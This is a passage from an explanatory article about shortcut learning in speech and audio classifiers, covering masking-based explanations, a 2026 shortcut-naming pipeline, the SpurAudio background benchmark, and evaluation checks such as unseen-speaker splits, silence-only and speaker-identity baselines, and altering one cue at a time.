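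If the classifier gives "happy" a probability of 90%, the log-odds are 2.2. Silencing the cough might lower the probability to 30% and the log-odds to −0.85, while silencing ordinary speech might barely change them, so the segments containing the cough would rank highest. Averaged over clips, the method's AUC for locating the coughs was 0.92, meaning that a segment with the cough ranked above one without it 92% of the time.

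The researchers also explained the prediction for one clip by a classifier trained on the original recordings, without planted coughs. The most important segment contained the word "great", followed by words such as "wonderful". The classifier may have used the lexical shortcut again, although the speaker's tone on those words could also have mattered.

A cough is an easy target because it is short and the researchers knew where it was. In 2026, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes tested a pipeline that doesn't require researchers to specify the shortcut in advance. They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds, such as applause, using clips in which that sound always occurred with a second one, such as laughter. Four of the five classifiers learned the second sound as a shortcut. The classifier for liquids, trained on clips that also contained female speech, had a recall of 0.847 when the speech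 was present and 0.579 when it was not.

The pipeline selects the most important tenth of each clip and asks six audio-language models to describe it. Another language model then summarises the descriptions across 30 clips, and the pipeline keeps only concepts that appear for at least three of the six models. It named the shortcut for applause (laughter), cars (male speech) and liquids (speaking). For birds recorded in wind, it produced only "continuous sound", and a person would have to play the clips to work out what that meant. The audio-language models also made mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion. These classifiers recognised everyday sounds, so whether the pipeline would name a subtler shortcut, such as a speaker's sex, is untested.

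### Large pretrained models share the weakness

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, May 2026) tested whether models trained on vast amounts of audio ignore the background. It used 16,378 clips, each mixing a main sound with an unrelated background 8 decibels quieter. A classifier received a few labelled examples of each sound and then had to recognise the sounds in new clips. In one condition, the new clips had the same backgrounds as the examples, while in the other the backgrounds changed, so that a background that had accompanied one sound could now accompany another.

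With Qwen2-Audio's encoder and a simple classifier that picks the class with the closest average, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 85.0%, so the error rate nearly tripled. Three other large encoders lost between 8 and 13 points with the same classifier. A small network trained from scratch lost 11 points, falling from 71.9% to 61.2%. Pretraining made the models much more accurate overall but did not reliably reduce the drop.

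The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of encoder. With Qwen2-Audio, the loss ranged from 1.5 to 14.6 points across eleven classifiers. In these tests, a new background mainly changed the length of a sound's vector, not its direction, so classifiers that compare distances lost the most. The classifier with the smallest loss groups all the test clips by similarity before labelling them, which a live assistant with one caller can't do.

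The Qwen2-Audio test shows that the model's frozen encoder produces vectors that mix a sound with its background. Because the benchmark uses everyday sounds and the test involved only the encoder, it doesn't show how often the full model would rely on the background when answering questions about a speaker's tone.

### Checks, and what each can miss

**Unseen speakers and corpora.** Each speaker should appear in either the training or the test data, never both. The model should then be tested on a collection that other people recorded elsewhere. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend this because a separate collection may not contain the same accidental links. Separating speakers is not enough by itself, since Liu and colleagues did so with the Pitt corpus and still got 98.9% from silence. A second collection can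 also share the first one's flaw, as the two English depression collections do because they follow the same interview format. If the score falls on the second collection, the cause may be a new language or different labelling rather than a shortcut.

One check is to train a classifier on only the silent parts of the recordings. It should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is often right well over 50% of the time. If it does better, something about the recording is correlated with the label. This check can't detect a link between the label and the speaker's sex or identity, or the interviewer's questions, since silence contains no voices. Ferrer and colleagues add that noise reduction may bring the score on silence down to chance while a difference remains in the parts with speech. Breaths and very quiet speech in the supposedly silent parts can also cause a false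 alarm.

**A speaker-identity baseline.** Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, shuffle the diagnoses between people, keeping one label for all of a person's recordings, and retrain the classifier on data in which the same people appear in both the training and test sets. The classifier can't learn the disease from shuffled labels, so any score above chance comes from recognising people. With voice recordings from 22 people, half with Parkinson's disease, the AUC was about 0.95 with shuffled labels and no higher with the real ones, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease.

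The method assumes one label per person, so it doesn't directly fit a confidence detector, where the same witness gives both sure and unsure answers. A simple substitute is to predict each speaker's most common label and measure how much the voice improves on that prediction. Ferrer and colleagues also recommend a baseline that uses only traits such as age, gender and accent, which would have exposed the imbalance in the Parkinson's recordings. That baseline can cover only traits that someone wrote down.

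A developer can test which cues a classifier uses by altering one at a time. Suppose the developer raises a man's whole answer by 9.7 semitones and changes nothing else. If the label changes from "sure" to "unsure", the classifier is using the pitch level. Adding only a final rise then shows whether it also uses the intended cue. This method finds only the cues that someone thinks of altering, and pitch-shifting software can leave traces that affect the label.

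Removing one cue can also leave others that a classifier can use instead. In TORGO, the most important features concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone as well as the speaker. After Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness, a classifier trained on the silent parts still scored 0.92.

Explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but the masking method works best when the shortcut occupies a short stretch of the clip. Fan noise, a poor phone line and a high average pitch last throughout, so silencing any one segment changes little. An explanation also locates the evidence without identifying it. If it highlights "sixties" in the second witness's answer, the classifier may be responding to the rise in pitch, to the word or to a chair creaking at that moment, and the developer has to alter each of them to find out.
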